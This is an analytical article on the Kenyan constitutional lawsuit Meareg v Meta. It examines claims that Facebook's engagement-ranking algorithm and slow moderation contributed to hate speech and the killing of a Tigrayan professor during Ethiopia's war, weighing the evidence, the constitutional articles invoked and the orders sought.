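# Meareg v Meta: the Kenyan lawsuit over Facebook's algorithm and the war in Tigray

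## What happened to the petitioners, and why did they sue in Kenya?

*Meareg v Meta* is a constitutional case before the High Court of Kenya about Facebook's part in the 2020–2022 war between Ethiopia's government and Tigrayan forces. Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, filed it in Nairobi in December 2022 against Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook. They say that Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which decides which posts each user sees and in what order, spread hatred and incitement during the war, and that Meta failed to take such posts down. Some of the posts were about Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor whom armed men shot dead in November 2021. Meta denies that a Kenyan court may hear the case, and by mid-November 2026 no court had decided whether the accusations are true.

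### The war, and why Facebook mattered in it

The war began in November 2020, after Tigray, Ethiopia's northernmost region, held an election that the federal government considered illegal and the government cut the region's funding in response (Solon, Prinsloo and Genga, *Facebook parent Meta sued for amplifying hate speech and incitement to violence*, 2022). Federal troops and allied Eritrean soldiers fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), an armed political group. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that 500,000 civilians died, including deaths from famine and the collapse of health services (ABC News, *Renewed fighting in northern Ethiopia effectively shatters peace deal*, 2026). The government and the TPLF signed a peace deal in Pretoria, South Africa, in November 2022, but began fighting again on 23 September 2026. On 4 October, government-allied forces entered Mekelle,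 the regional capital. An official of the new administration there described the TPLF's forces as collapsing, while one of their commanders was calling for volunteers (ABC News, *Ethiopia's Tigray rebels urged to disarm as commander vows to fight on*, 2026). By November, medical workers in Tigray were warning that civilians might go without emergency treatment (allAfrica, *Renewed Fighting in Tigray Pushes Its Fragile Healthcare System Closer to Collapse*, 2026).

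Ethiopians had few other sources of news about the first war. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that governments had repressed the country's press for decades and that people turned to Facebook instead. Meta had reason to know this by December 2021, when the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions about posts, cited expert briefings that Ethiopian media carried little or nothing about the areas at war and that Ethiopians used Facebook to fill the gap. Protesters had also used Facebook to organise in 2018, in the movement that brought down the leader of the ruling coalition. Abrham Meareg had that episode in mind when he saw what people were writing about his father.

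### The posts about Meareg Amare, and his death

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region, and had lived in Bahir Dar for several years. He did not use Facebook, according to Just Security's *Facebook Beware*. His son is named Abrham Meareg because Ethiopians take their father's first name as a second name. The first name is used as the short form.

The fullest account of his case is Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). Amnesty is not neutral, because it takes part in the proceedings on the petitioners' side and the second petitioner was on its staff. But the report's footnotes show where each fact comes from, and many come from the family or from press reports of the lawsuit.

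On 9 October 2021 someone posted the professor's photograph on "BDU Staff", an anonymously run Facebook page with more than 50,000 followers, and wrote that he was hiding at the university, where he worked, and had committed "abuses". Commenters called him a snake and a danger to the Amhara, the region's main ethnic group. A second post the next day included his photograph and the name of his neighbourhood. Its author accused him of helping to massacre people, assisting TPLF attacks nearby, being a corrupt property owner and stealing huge sums of money. Abrham has sworn that the accusations were false. Amnesty International reproduces a screenshot of the first post but relies on a press report of the lawsuit for the contents of the second.

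Accounts of the case often don't distinguish the posts from the comments. In the affidavit that Solon and colleagues quote, Abrham wrote that the posts leaked his father's address and called for his death. *Death by design* (2022), by Foxglove, a non-profit group that supports the lawsuit, describes the posts in much the same way. In Amnesty's more detailed version, the second post named a neighbourhood, not a house, and the calls for violence came from commenters. Doxing, or publishing a person's private details without consent, can be dangerous even without an exact address, particularly in a city at odds with that person's ethnic group. But on Amnesty's version, a reviewer who opened only the post would have found accusations and a location, and missed the incitement in the comments.

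A friend alerted Abrham to the posts. He told Amnesty International that some commenters were asking why anyone wasted time writing on Facebook when they could go and get the professor in his house. From 14 October he repeatedly reported the posts through Facebook's reporting function and heard nothing back. "I knew it was a death sentence for my father," he said later. His mother, Nigist Hailu, remembered that when she and her husband came home from a stay in Addis Ababa, neighbours who had been on good terms with them avoided them.

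On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him outside his house. Some press reports wrongly date the killing to October, the month of the posts. Foxglove says he was shot in the legs and back, while Amnesty says the legs and chest. The petitioners say he lay in the street for seven hours while the attackers threatened to shoot anyone who gave him medical help. Nigist Hailu was at church when a friend called. Abrham says Amhara militants afterwards took over the family's home. Nigist fled to Addis Ababa, and the family later left for the United States. Abrham gives an address in Minnesota in the court papers, Meareg and Tekle's *Petition* (2022).

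Abrham was not there when his father was killed, but neighbours who saw the attack told him that the killers repeatedly referred to the Facebook post as people tried to give first aid. This is the most direct public evidence that the posts led to the killing, and it is second-hand. The police told his mother that the attackers had called her husband "junta", a term of abuse for Tigrayans that commenters had also used under the post. The word was so common during the war that it is only weak evidence that the gunmen had seen the page. Foxglove writes that the murderers learned from Facebook who the professor was and where to find him, but this is hard to be sure of, since he was well known and had lived in Bahir Dar for years. If the neighbours' testimony holds up, it supports a different and perhaps more plausible link, that the posts gave the men their motive.

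Facebook answered Abrham on 11 November, eight days after the killing and four weeks after his first report. By his account, the company told him it would remove the post for violating its community standards, the rules on what users may publish. Two days earlier, Meta had published a blog post about its work to protect people in Ethiopia. Abrham also says that one of the posts kept circulating until December 2022, the month he sued.

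Meta has said little in public about these events. On the day of the filing, it cited its staff with local knowledge and its growing ability to catch forbidden posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. When Amnesty International put its findings to the company in October 2023, Meta disagreed with them and declined to comment further because of the litigation. We therefore have only Abrham's word for the dates of the reports and the reply. But those dates could be checked against Meta's records, which makes them a safer part of his case than claims about the killers' motives.

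### Fisseha Tekle

The second petitioner, Fisseha Tekle, researched human rights abuses in Ethiopia for Amnesty International. He covered violence by all sides and documented Facebook posts that, the petitioners say, led to killings. He lost no relative to the posts he complains of, but he also suffered from the problem he was researching.

The attacks on Fisseha began in May 2020, before the war, and came from both supporters and opponents of the government. He told Amnesty International that Tigrayans attacked him when he wrote about abuses against Amhara people, and pro-government Amhara did so when he wrote about abuses against Tigrayans. The worst attacks came in February 2021, when someone leaked Amnesty's unpublished report on a massacre in the Tigrayan town of Axum. Media outlets claimed that Fisseha was Tigrayan and that his wife's family had ties to a founder of the TPLF. Facebook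 users copied and shared the claims, and some wrote that he should be "hunted". One post that Amnesty reproduces calls him a traitor and a defender of the "junta".

Fisseha also reported such posts. He complains that Facebook sometimes didn't answer and sometimes replied, after a long wait, that the post did not violate its community standards. He thinks those decisions were wrong, whereas Abrham's complaint is that Facebook made the correct decision too late.

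He lives in Kenya, and has sworn that he was living there when people posted the threats. He keeps away from the Ethiopian community in the country and believes he cannot safely go home. Nobody has reported a physical attack on him. His injury is fear and isolation, which are easier to connect with Facebook than a murder is, because the threats were on the platform. Amnesty says he is taking part in the lawsuit in a personal capacity. It is unclear whether he still works for Amnesty. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) calls him a former researcher, while Gathimba, writing in November 2026, calls him an Amnesty legal adviser.

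### The Katiba Institute, the lawyers and the interested parties

The third petitioner, the Katiba Institute, works to defend Kenya's constitution and does not claim to have been threatened. It sues in the public interest on behalf of people other than the three petitioners, including Facebook users in Kenya to whom the algorithm showed hateful or dangerous posts. Including these users connects the case to Kenya in a way that the story of a professor in Bahir Dar does not. Meta has objected that the institute does not show that discriminatory moderation affected people in Kenya.

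Mercy Mutemi of the Nairobi firm Nzili and Sumbi Advocates represents Abrham and Fisseha, with Foxglove's support. Ochiel Dudley has argued for the Katiba Institute, and the firm Coulson Harney has argued for Meta.

Seven organisations have joined as interested parties, which under Kenyan procedure lets them take part without being petitioners or respondents. Amnesty International's *Kenya*, a notice for a hearing in September 2024, lists Amnesty itself, the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, Article 19, the Kenya Human Rights Commission and Global Witness. The other two are the Law Society of Kenya and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state body, unlike the similarly named Kenya Human Rights Commission, which is non-governmental. The seven are not neutral advisers to the court, and five of them argued against Meta's attempt to end the case early, according to the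 High Court of Kenya's ruling in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The court had no papers on that point from the other two.

### Why Nairobi

The petitioners' reasons for suing in Kenya depend on the difference between content moderation and Facebook's recommendation algorithm. In content moderation, software or a human reviewer checks a post against the community standards, then removes it, limits it or leaves it alone. The recommendation algorithm selects and orders the online posts that each user sees, favouring those the user is likely to interact with. The extra reach a post gains this way is called amplification. A post that breaks no rules may reach almost nobody, while one that breaks several may spread widely in the hours or weeks before a reviewer opens it. The two processes overlap somewhat, because moderation software can also demote a post, which leaves it online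 but lower in people's feeds.

The petitioners say that the algorithm spread the posts about the professor to more people, and that the moderators left them up when his son reported them. Only the moderation was done from an office in Africa, by reviewers in Nairobi. Meta told the court that it has no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, and the algorithm affects the country mainly through what Kenyan users see in their feeds.

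The moderators worked for Sama, a company that labelled data in Nairobi for training AI systems. In 2019 Meta hired Sama to review posts, which it had never done before, and it recruited people from across Africa. Amnesty International reports that a team of about 25 covered Ethiopia in Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo. Several interested parties told the court that the Nairobi office was handling posts from most of sub-Saharan Africa, including Ethiopia and Kenya, when the petitioners sued.

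Abrham has sworn that the failure to take down the posts about his father happened in the Nairobi office. That is a reasonable inference from the office's job, but the High Court of Kenya has so far recorded his statement without testing it. A former Sama moderator whom Amnesty calls Taye said that when reviewers in Nairobi noticed a new term of incitement against Tigrayans, they told quality analysts, who passed it on to specialists in Ireland, and an answer could take months. If the reports about Abrham's father were held up in that process, part of the failure may have happened in Dublin or California.

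The petitioners have other reasons for choosing Kenya. Fisseha lives there and fears returning to Ethiopia, the Katiba Institute is Kenyan, and Facebook has many users in the country. These reasons do little to connect Abrham's claim to Kenya, because he lives in Minnesota and Ethiopians killed his father in Ethiopia, so his claim depends on the office in Nairobi. Sama stopped moderating for Meta in March 2023, three months after the petition, and Meta now argues that it has too little connection to Kenya for a Kenyan court to judge it. The petitioners reply that the reviewers were in Nairobi at the relevant time, October 2021.

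## What is Facebook's algorithm said to have done, and how good is the evidence?

The Nairobi office may get the case into a Kenyan court, but the petitioners' larger accusation is that Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which nobody in Nairobi ran, is to blame for the amount of hatred users see. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta sued for £2bn over Ethiopia hate speech revealed by Bureau* (2022) quotes their petition: "This ecosystem has been created by design." To connect that design with the death of Meareg Amare, the petitioners have to show that the posts about him stayed up, that ranking showed them to more people, and that this wider reach contributed to his killing. The public evidence that the posts stayed up is good. The evidence that ranking spread them is indirect, and there is almost none that connects the extra reach to the gunmen.

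### How ranking by engagement works

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), also the name of the engagement measure behind the change. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the news feed, explained that Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to interact with and show those higher up. Tekle (2022) put both announcements before the court in *2nd Petitioner's Supporting Affidavit to the Petition*. Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being, but Amnesty International regards it as a response to falling engagement.

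The petitioners argue that Facebook scores each post by how many reactions, comments and shares it expects the post to get. They say that inflammatory posts get more of these than calm ones, so they rank higher and more people see them, and that users then learn what gets attention and post more of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook's software gives a reaction 1 point, a share 5 and a comment 10, and has two posts to show a woman in Bahir Dar. One is her cousin's wedding photograph. The software predicts a 30% chance that she reacts to it, a 4% chance that she comments and a 1% chance that she shares it, so the photograph scores 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.75. The other post accuses a neighbour of treason. Its chances of a reaction, a comment and a share are 10%, 12% and 6%, so it scores 0.10 + 1.20 + 0.30 = 1.60 and goes to the top of her feed. A comment defending the neighbour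 counts as much as one threatening him. If every interaction counted for one point, the photograph would rank first, by 0.35 to 0.28. Putting a high weight on the kind of response that hatred provokes is enough to promote the accusation, even if nobody programs a preference for hatred.

Facebook changed the real weights several times. An internal list, which Amnesty International dates to 2020, gave 15 points to a comment, 2 to a "love" or "care" reaction, 1.5 to a share and nothing to an angry reaction. The weights by then don't quite fit the usual story that Facebook rewarded anger and sharing. But they gave comments a lot of weight, and people called for violence against the professor in comments. Facebook left some comments out of the score, such as those of a single character, but the list had no exception for hateful ones.

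### The documents that Frances Haugen disclosed

Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked at Facebook from June 2019 to May 2021 and gave internal documents to the American authorities. Many of the passages that campaigners quote are individual employees' opinions. One wrote in 2019 that rule-breaking content was more likely to go viral than harmless content, which supports the second step of the argument. The claim that users learn to post more of the same has thinner support. In 2020 an employee only asked whether Facebook would look for ranking models that might be "unduly incentivizing problematic content".

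The experiments in the documents are better evidence, because someone changed the system and measured what happened. In 2019 an employee tested a limit on resharing and reported that it reduced several kinds of harm, including messages with calls to violence. It also lowered MSI, which counts shares, but other core measures of engagement did not move. The employee suggested keeping the limit for emergencies and considering a weaker, permanent one. In an undated memo about another experiment, the author wrote that fundamental changes to how posts go viral worked best against content that could lead to violence in crises, and gave Sri Lanka and Ethiopia as examples. Facebook thus had reason to believe that its design helped dangerous posts spread, but the experiments don't show whether it did so for any particular post.

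Campaigners have emphasised a document from April 2020 about "soft actions", which are measures short of removal, such as showing a post to fewer people. According to the document, "Mark doesn't think we should go broad", and Facebook wouldn't launch the measures "if there were material trade-offs with MSI". Amnesty International concludes that Zuckerberg stopped safety measures to protect engagement. Gathimba instead reads the document as showing that Facebook preferred soft actions to removing posts because removal would hurt MSI. The quoted words favour Amnesty's reading because they express concern that the soft actions themselves would lower MSI. But the same document names Ethiopia as a country where Facebook would temporarily try such measures. It is therefore good evidence of the company's general priorities but poor evidence that Zuckerberg withheld these measures from Ethiopia.

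Haugen also left Facebook five months before anyone posted about the professor. Her documents can't show how the algorithm ranked posts in October 2021.

### Did the posts stay up?

Local organisations that work with Facebook give some support to Abrham Meareg's account of his unanswered reports. Facebook's "trusted partner" programme lets selected organisations flag dangerous posts through a special channel. According to Amnesty International, partners in Ethiopia told Business Insider anonymously that they had flagged the posts about the professor through that channel and again in two video meetings in October 2021. Meta agreed only to monitor the posts. One partner remembered Facebook saying, "We are not arbiters of the truth." Another organisation in the programme, Network Against Hate Speech, complained that Meta often failed to reply and left flagged material up for months.

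If the partners are right, people at Meta knew of the posts while the professor was alive and decided to leave them up. This seems to me the most important factual claim in the public material, although the witnesses are anonymous. Meta's records of the meetings could confirm or refute it.

Abrham's statement that a post stayed online until December 2022 also has some support. Foxglove wrote that one post was still live less than a week before the lawsuit, and WKNO FM (2022), an American radio station, reported that some remained up in the week of the filing. DW reported that Facebook removed "the post" eight days after the killing, but these reports could all be true if Facebook removed one post and missed another.

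The delay may have an explanation that the petitioners don't give. Two days before Meta answered Abrham, two of its managers, Ndegwa and Smith (2021), announced in a blog post, *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, that the company had temporarily widened its rules and would remove claims that individuals were spies, traitors or informants. They did not say when the change took effect, so the accusations against Abrham's father may not have clearly broken the rules in October. If so, the people who wrote the rules would be more at fault than the reviewers, though the calls for violence in the comments were still a reason to act.

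### Was Facebook equipped to catch such posts?

The petitioners say the professor's case was typical, because Meta spent too little on moderation in Ethiopia. Meta's staff seem to have agreed for a time. According to press reports cited by Amnesty International, they found in 2020 that Facebook had no software to detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, and in 2021 they described the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and rated the company's capacity to respond there at zero out of three.

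The best-known evidence for this is the size of the Nairobi team, about 25 people for three of Ethiopia's 85 languages (86 in some versions). Amnesty International took the figure of 25 from a Just Security article co-written by Rosa Curling, a director of Foxglove, where it appears in a passage about the petition. Foxglove's statement on the day of the filing doesn't include it. The figure can therefore be traced only to the petitioners' side, and Amnesty's use of it is not a second confirmation. It may still be right, since Foxglove also works with former moderators from Nairobi, and Meta gave no competing figure in its replies.

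The count of languages is less reliable. Fisseha Tekle's affidavit lists ten languages that moderators handled in Nairobi, and four of them are spoken in Ethiopia: Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo and Somali. Ndegwa and Smith name the same four. A missing language also would not explain what happened to Abrham's reports, because the posts came from a page about a university in the Amhara region and were probably in Amharic, which the Nairobi team could read.

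Meta's defence often conflates human review with automated detection. In November 2021 it had people who could review posts in all four languages, but its software could find hate speech before anyone reported it in only two, Amharic and Oromo. In *How Facebook Is Preparing for Ethiopia's 2021 General Election* (2021), published four months before the posts about the professor, Meta had already said it had this software. The gap that its staff had found in 2020 had therefore partly closed, but Meta still depended on users to report posts in Tigrinya and Somali.

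Ndegwa and Smith also reported that Meta had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, or about 500 a day, and had found 98% of them before any user complained. These figures contradict the claim that Meta did nothing, but they don't show how much hate speech it missed, because the 98% is a share of what it caught. The percentage could have been the same if Meta had caught only one hateful post in ten.

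Two outside checks give some idea of what Facebook's moderation missed. DFRLab's *Influential Ethiopian social media accounts stoke violence along ethnic lines* (2021) reports that researchers showed Meta 27 items. Meta deleted 15 for incitement and judged the other 12 to be within its rules, in some cases because users had shared them to condemn them. For *'Now is the time to kill'* (2022), Global Witness worked with Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen. They took 12 of the worst examples of hate speech in Amharic on Facebook, four each against Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people, and submitted them as advertisements. Facebook approved all 12. After Meta admitted the mistake, the investigators submitted two more, which Facebook approved within hours. The investigators deleted the advertisements before anyone could see them.

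Facebook's failure to stop any of the 14 test advertisements is striking, because the texts included open calls to kill and users had already reported the first 12 as posts. Five of those 12 posts were still on Facebook. But the sample was small, covered a single language and came from the months after the killing, and the test provides no evidence about how Facebook ranks posts. Meta replied that it can review advertisements again once they are live, and the test ended too early to check this. Global Witness argues that moderation of ordinary posts must be worse, since Facebook claims to hold advertisements to a stricter standard. That doesn't quite follow, because users report ordinary posts and nobody could report these advertisements. Global Witness is also an interested party in the lawsuit, which draws on the test, according to Global Witness' *Africa*. This matters less than it would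 for an interview study, because others can easily repeat the test.

A case before the Oversight Board suggests that a lack of competent staff was not Meta's only problem. In July 2021 a user wrote in Amharic that TPLF forces had killed and raped people in Raya Kobo and other towns in the Amhara region, and that Tigrayan civilians had helped them. Facebook's software flagged the post, an Amharic-speaking moderator removed it, and a second one upheld the removal. Meta then overruled them and restored the post. In December the Board told Meta to take it down again (Oversight Board, *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*). The software and the moderators had reached the result the Board wanted, and people above them in the company made the error, as the trusted partners say also happened in the professor's case. Meta complied but disliked the Board's reasoning about unverified rumours, which it thought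 would impose "a journalistic publishing standard on people" (Culliford 2022).

The Board also recommended an independent study, to be finished within six months, of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hatred and rumours in Ethiopia. Meta promised in January 2022 to "assess the feasibility". It later described the recommendation as work it already did, but published nothing to show this, according to the Oversight Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024). The study might have provided the independent evidence that both sides now lack.

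### Did ranking widen their reach?

Amnesty International argues that Facebook's algorithms must have ranked and spread hateful posts like these, because the algorithms order everything in the feed. They certainly ranked the posts, but ranking can push a post down as well as up. Measuring amplification requires a comparison, such as a feed that shows the newest posts first. Many of the page's 50,000 followers might have seen the posts about the professor under any system.

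Some of the evidence suggests that the algorithm may have limited the posts' reach. An internal memo from 2019 records that MSI had led people to see more links reshared by friends and fewer from pages, and the attacks on the professor came from a page. Ndegwa and Smith wrote in November 2021 that Facebook was "continuing" to reduce the spread of content that had passed through a chain of two or more people. Amnesty International treats this as a measure that came a year too late, but "continuing" suggests that it was already in force, perhaps in October, when users were sharing the posts. However, a post with many comments would still have scored well under the revised weights. Without data, nobody outside Meta can tell which effect was stronger.

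The data that would show whether Facebook's algorithm amplified these posts are not public. I have found no view count for either post about the professor. DW reported that users had shared some of them over 50,000 times, but Amnesty and Foxglove give no such figure, and the number is suspiciously close to the page's follower count. There are partial numbers for the attacks on Fisseha. A post from May 2020, by an account with over 125,000 followers, got more than 2,300 likes, 222 comments and 549 shares. Fisseha concedes in the affidavit that he cannot tell how many people saw it. An account of that size could get those numbers from its own followers, so they don't show that the algorithm amplified the post either.

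Meta can count a post's views, since the Raya Kobo decision gave a figure of about 5,000 for the post in that case. For the posts about the professor, a court would need to know the total number of views, how many came from the page's followers, from friends' shares and from recommendations to strangers, and how high the posts ranked in each case. It could then ask an expert to estimate the posts' reach under a different ranking.

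Experiments could help answer the general question by giving some randomly chosen users a feed ranked by engagement and others a chronological one, then comparing how much hostile content each group sees or how they feel about their opponents afterwards. A clear result would make the petitioners' mechanism more believable. But it would be an average over many users and posts, probably in another country and under a later version of the algorithm, so it could not show how far two posts spread in Bahir Dar in October 2021 or what a particular reader did after seeing them.

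Meta has said that fewer than 10% of Ethiopians use Facebook. That is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook inflamed the whole country, but an incomplete one, because users pass on what they read. Fisseha's relatives in Addis Ababa heard the accusations against him from people who had seen them on Facebook. The reply has little force against Abrham's claim, because a handful of readers in one city would have been enough to cause the harm he alleges.

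### Did that reach contribute to the killing?

Amnesty International's October 2023 report makes the fullest case against Facebook's algorithm. Its researchers worked from February to July 2023, read the published Haugen documents, and interviewed six people harmed by posts and nine experts, journalists and moderators. They had no data from inside Facebook about the posts. Two of the six were the petitioners Abrham and Fisseha, so the report partly repeats their evidence instead of testing it. It presents four cases as illustrations. These were chosen because harm followed, so they can't show how often such posts lead to harm.

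Another case resembles the professor's. In December 2020 several Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman in the Oromia region, of supporting an armed group. Militiamen killed him and his son Dawit in late 2022. His daughter Freweyni, who wasn't there, heard from relatives that the killers had repeated the accusations from Facebook. This similar, independent account makes the neighbours' story in Bahir Dar more credible, but it is also second-hand, and nearly two years passed between the posts and the attack.

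Amnesty International concludes that Meta "contributed" to violations of the right to life. It takes the word from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, under which a company contributes to a harm if its conduct materially raises the risk, even if that conduct would not have caused the harm by itself. This is easier to prove than the claim that the professor would have lived if Facebook had acted differently. Amnesty states that it did not assess responsibility under Kenyan law. A United Nations commission of experts was more cautious. It found in 2023 that hate speech, particularly online, had created a climate in which people became targets, but called for further independent investigation of how far such speech had contributed to the violence.

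Even if the neighbours are right that the gunmen talked about the post, the men may have followed the page or a friend may have shown them the post, and then ranking might have made no difference. The argument about moderation is simpler, because it only requires that the men saw a post that Facebook should have removed. But the posts had been up for several days when Abrham first reported them, and anyone who had read them by then would have remembered the professor's name and neighbourhood after Facebook took the posts down. To show that removing the posts after his report would have made a difference, the petitioners would need to know who the attackers were and when they saw the posts. Meta's records could help with that only if someone first identified the men.

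## Which rights does the petition invoke, and what could the court order?

The petitioners could win part of their case without proving that Facebook contributed to the professor's death. Only one of their claims is about the right to life. The others concern privacy, dignity, equal treatment, safe services and fair decisions, and some of these require no evidence about the gunmen.

### How a constitution can bind a company

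Kenya's constitution binds companies as well as the government. Article 2(1) of Kenya's *Constitution* makes it binding on "all persons and all State organs", Article 20(1) repeats this for the Bill of Rights, and "persons" includes companies. In the United States, the constitution mainly restrains the government, so a company that mistreats its users may break a statute or a contract but rarely violates the constitution. The wider reach of Kenya's constitution is one reason why Tech Policy Press' *How Lawsuits in Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable* calls Kenya a potentially receptive place for such lawsuits.

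Kenyan judges have applied the rule to disputes between businesses. In 2023 the Supreme Court let a beer distributor, Bia Tosha, pursue a constitutional claim against Kenya Breweries over delivery routes, although their contract called for arbitration (K24 TV reported the decision). That year the Court of Appeal said Meta had no arguable case that being foreign exempts it from the constitution. It wrote, in a passage recorded by the High Court of Kenya, that the constitution "binds every person within the Republic", but Meta replies that it isn't within the Republic.

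Even if the Bill of Rights binds Meta, the court must decide how far a company's duties under it extend. A company plainly shouldn't publish someone's home address itself, but it is harder to argue that the company must protect a person from strangers who want to kill him, which is normally the job of the police.

### The claims, article by article

The Article 26 right-to-life claim resembles a negligence claim. Meareg and Tekle argue that Meta owed a duty of care to train its software in languages other than English, employ enough moderators and take down posts once it knew of them, and that people died because it neglected this duty. They also say better software would have flagged the posts about the professor before many people saw them. But by their own count, the first post "quickly" drew 11 shares, 135 likes and 40 comments, and the second a little over 40 likes. Unless those numbers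 later grew enormously, DW's figure of 50,000 shares is wrong and the posts never went viral. The claim therefore depends more on Meta's failure to act on Abrham's reports than on its failure to stop hateful posts from going viral.

Article 31(c) protects people from the unnecessary disclosure of information about their family or private affairs. The petitioners apply it to doxing and count the professor's name, photograph, ethnicity and workplace as private, though his students knew most of that. A better example is the second post, which said his house was in Kebele 13, a small neighbourhood. The posts about Fisseha named his wife and the country where the couple live.

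The claims under Article 28 (dignity) and Article 29 (security of the person, including freedom from degrading treatment) concern what Facebook shows people. Fisseha was in Kenya when he read that he looked like a hyena and spied for the TPLF, so this injury happened there. Abrham says the first post forced him to relive his father's death for as long as it stayed up. The petitioners extend the claim to every user who saw such posts. A court may hesitate to accept this, because reading something vile about a stranger is far from being subjected to cruel or degrading treatment.

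Article 33(2) lists speech that freedom of expression does not cover, such as war propaganda, incitement to violence and hate speech. The petitioners say that Meta violates the article by carrying and promoting such speech. This is a strained reading, since a clause that withdraws protection from some speech does not by itself forbid companies from carrying it. Elsewhere they say only that Meta violates the article's "spirit". The clause is more useful to them for answering a defence, because if the posts fall under it, Meta can't argue that removing them would have infringed their authors' constitutional freedom of expression.

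Article 46 gives consumers a right to services of reasonable quality and to protection of their health and safety, and it covers private businesses as well as public bodies. The petitioners call Facebook a defective product. This claim suits Fisseha and the Kenyan users better than the professor, who didn't use Facebook and is therefore hard to class as a consumer.

Article 47 covers fair administrative action, and Kenya's Fair Administrative Action Act of 2015 extends to non-state bodies, including companies, whose decisions affect people's rights. The facts here favor Abrham. When Facebook told him that it had removed the first post, he checked and found it still online. In March 2022 he asked Facebook to close the whole BDU Staff page. Facebook refused two hours later and advised him to unfollow or block the page. This may be the easiest claim to prove, because a court can judge whether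 these replies were reasonable without knowing who killed his father or what the killers had read.

### The discrimination claim

Under Article 27, the petitioners compare Ethiopia with the United States. On 6 January 2021, a crowd attacked the Capitol in Washington while Congress was confirming the result of the presidential election. The petitioners say that within hours Facebook turned on its break-glass measures, temporary changes to the algorithm and moderation that remove dangerous content faster or slow its spread. Ethiopia had been at war for two months by then, and they say it never got the same protection.

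The petitioners' allies have sometimes overstated this claim. In its statement on the filing, Amnesty International said the petitioners claimed that Facebook made none of these adjustments in Ethiopia. Meareg and Tekle actually wrote that the measures "have not all been adopted" for Kenya and Ethiopia. Their claim is easier to defend, because Meta had widened its rules and reduced the spread of some reshared posts in Ethiopia by November 2021. The court can also check it, since Meta must know which measures it used in each country and when, and a judge could ask for that information.

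The petitioners also weaken their own claim that Meta restrains its algorithm to protect Americans but not people elsewhere. They cite Myanmar, where Facebook cut the reach of highly viral posts during a conflict, and India, where it adapted its ranking for commercial reasons. These examples show that Facebook can change the algorithm for a single country, but also that it has sometimes done so for people outside the rich world.

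The petitioners must tie the unequal treatment to a prohibited ground of discrimination, and they name race and ethnic and social origin. Meta sorts its revenue by region, with all of Africa in a category called "Rest of World", and the petitioners say that the regions that earn Meta the most get the best protection. They claim that 87% of Meta's budget against misinformation goes to the United States. Meta could answer that treating regions differently because of revenue isn't treating them differently because of race, and that Latin America is in the same category. But Article 27 also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others, so the court need not find that anyone at Meta meant to disadvantage Africans.

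Even a proven difference may not explain what happened in Bahir Dar, because measures that slow viral posts would have done little about a post with 11 shares. For Abrham, the more relevant inequality is in moderation, specifically whether an American who reported a similar threat would have waited four weeks.

### The orders

The petitioners ask the court to declare that Meta violated their rights and to award damages. They also want orders that Meta must:

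- stop recommending inciteful, hateful and dangerous content within 14 days, demote it wherever it appears, and make crisis measures available in Kenya and the other countries whose posts Nairobi reviewed;
- train its software within 60 days to catch such content in all the local languages of those countries, and translate the community standards and help pages into them;
- prove within 30 days that it has enough moderators who speak those languages and work in fair conditions;
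- apologise within 14 days, including on Zuckerberg's own Facebook account, for leaving the posts up and "thereby causing" the professor's death.

The Katiba Institute describes the steps that Facebook took after the Capitol riot as the least that Meta should do to demote incitement.

A court is unlikely to grant all this as drafted. Sixty days is not long enough to build reliable detection for all of Ethiopia's languages, let alone those of the whole region. An order never to recommend hateful content would put Meta in breach as soon as its software missed a post. But Article 23 lets Kenyan judges grant whatever relief they consider appropriate, so they could order something narrower, such as a crisis plan for Ethiopia and sworn evidence of how many moderators read Amharic or Tigrinya.

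### The size of the fund

The petitioners propose two funds as an alternative to a hearing on damages. Meta would pay 250 billion Kenyan shillings (KSh) into one for victims of the violations in general, and KSh 50 billion into the other for people in Kenya to whom Facebook showed hateful posts that someone had paid to promote. Meta would have 14 days to pay, and the court would then decide what each victim should get.

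Published figures differ because some writers count one fund and some count both. The headline of The Standard's *Facebook sued for Sh250b in Kenyan Court over role in Ethiopian War* gives only the larger fund, while CIVICUS's interview with Mercy Mutemi, *The algorithm increases harmful content’s reach*, gives $2.4 billion for both. The Katiba Institute converts KSh 250 billion to $2 billion, or 125 shillings to the dollar, and the other figures are consistent with that rate.

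| Shillings | Dollars at 125 to 1 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | $2.0 billion | The general fund |
| 50 billion | $0.4 billion | The fund for sponsored posts |
| 300 billion | $2.4 billion | Both funds |
| 200 billion | $1.6 billion | Amnesty International's figure in 2022, which is not in the petition |

The last figure may come from an earlier draft or be an error. Facebook's former moderators are also seeking $1.6 billion in a separate case, according to TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*.

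The petitioners don't explain how they arrived at KSh 250 billion, and the Katiba Institute calls the amounts provisional. The two funds together equal about 2% of Meta's 2021 revenue of $117.9 billion.

### Who is responsible for what an algorithm promotes?

All of these orders depend on Meta being liable for harm that began with other people's words. Lawyers call this intermediary liability, and it is one of the questions the High Court has identified for a larger bench to decide.

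The petitioners argue that they are suing Meta over its own conduct. Users wrote the posts about the professor, but Meta's software determined who saw them, and Meta earns money from the attention. Meta is even more involved in advertisements, because it approves the text and charges a fee to spread it.

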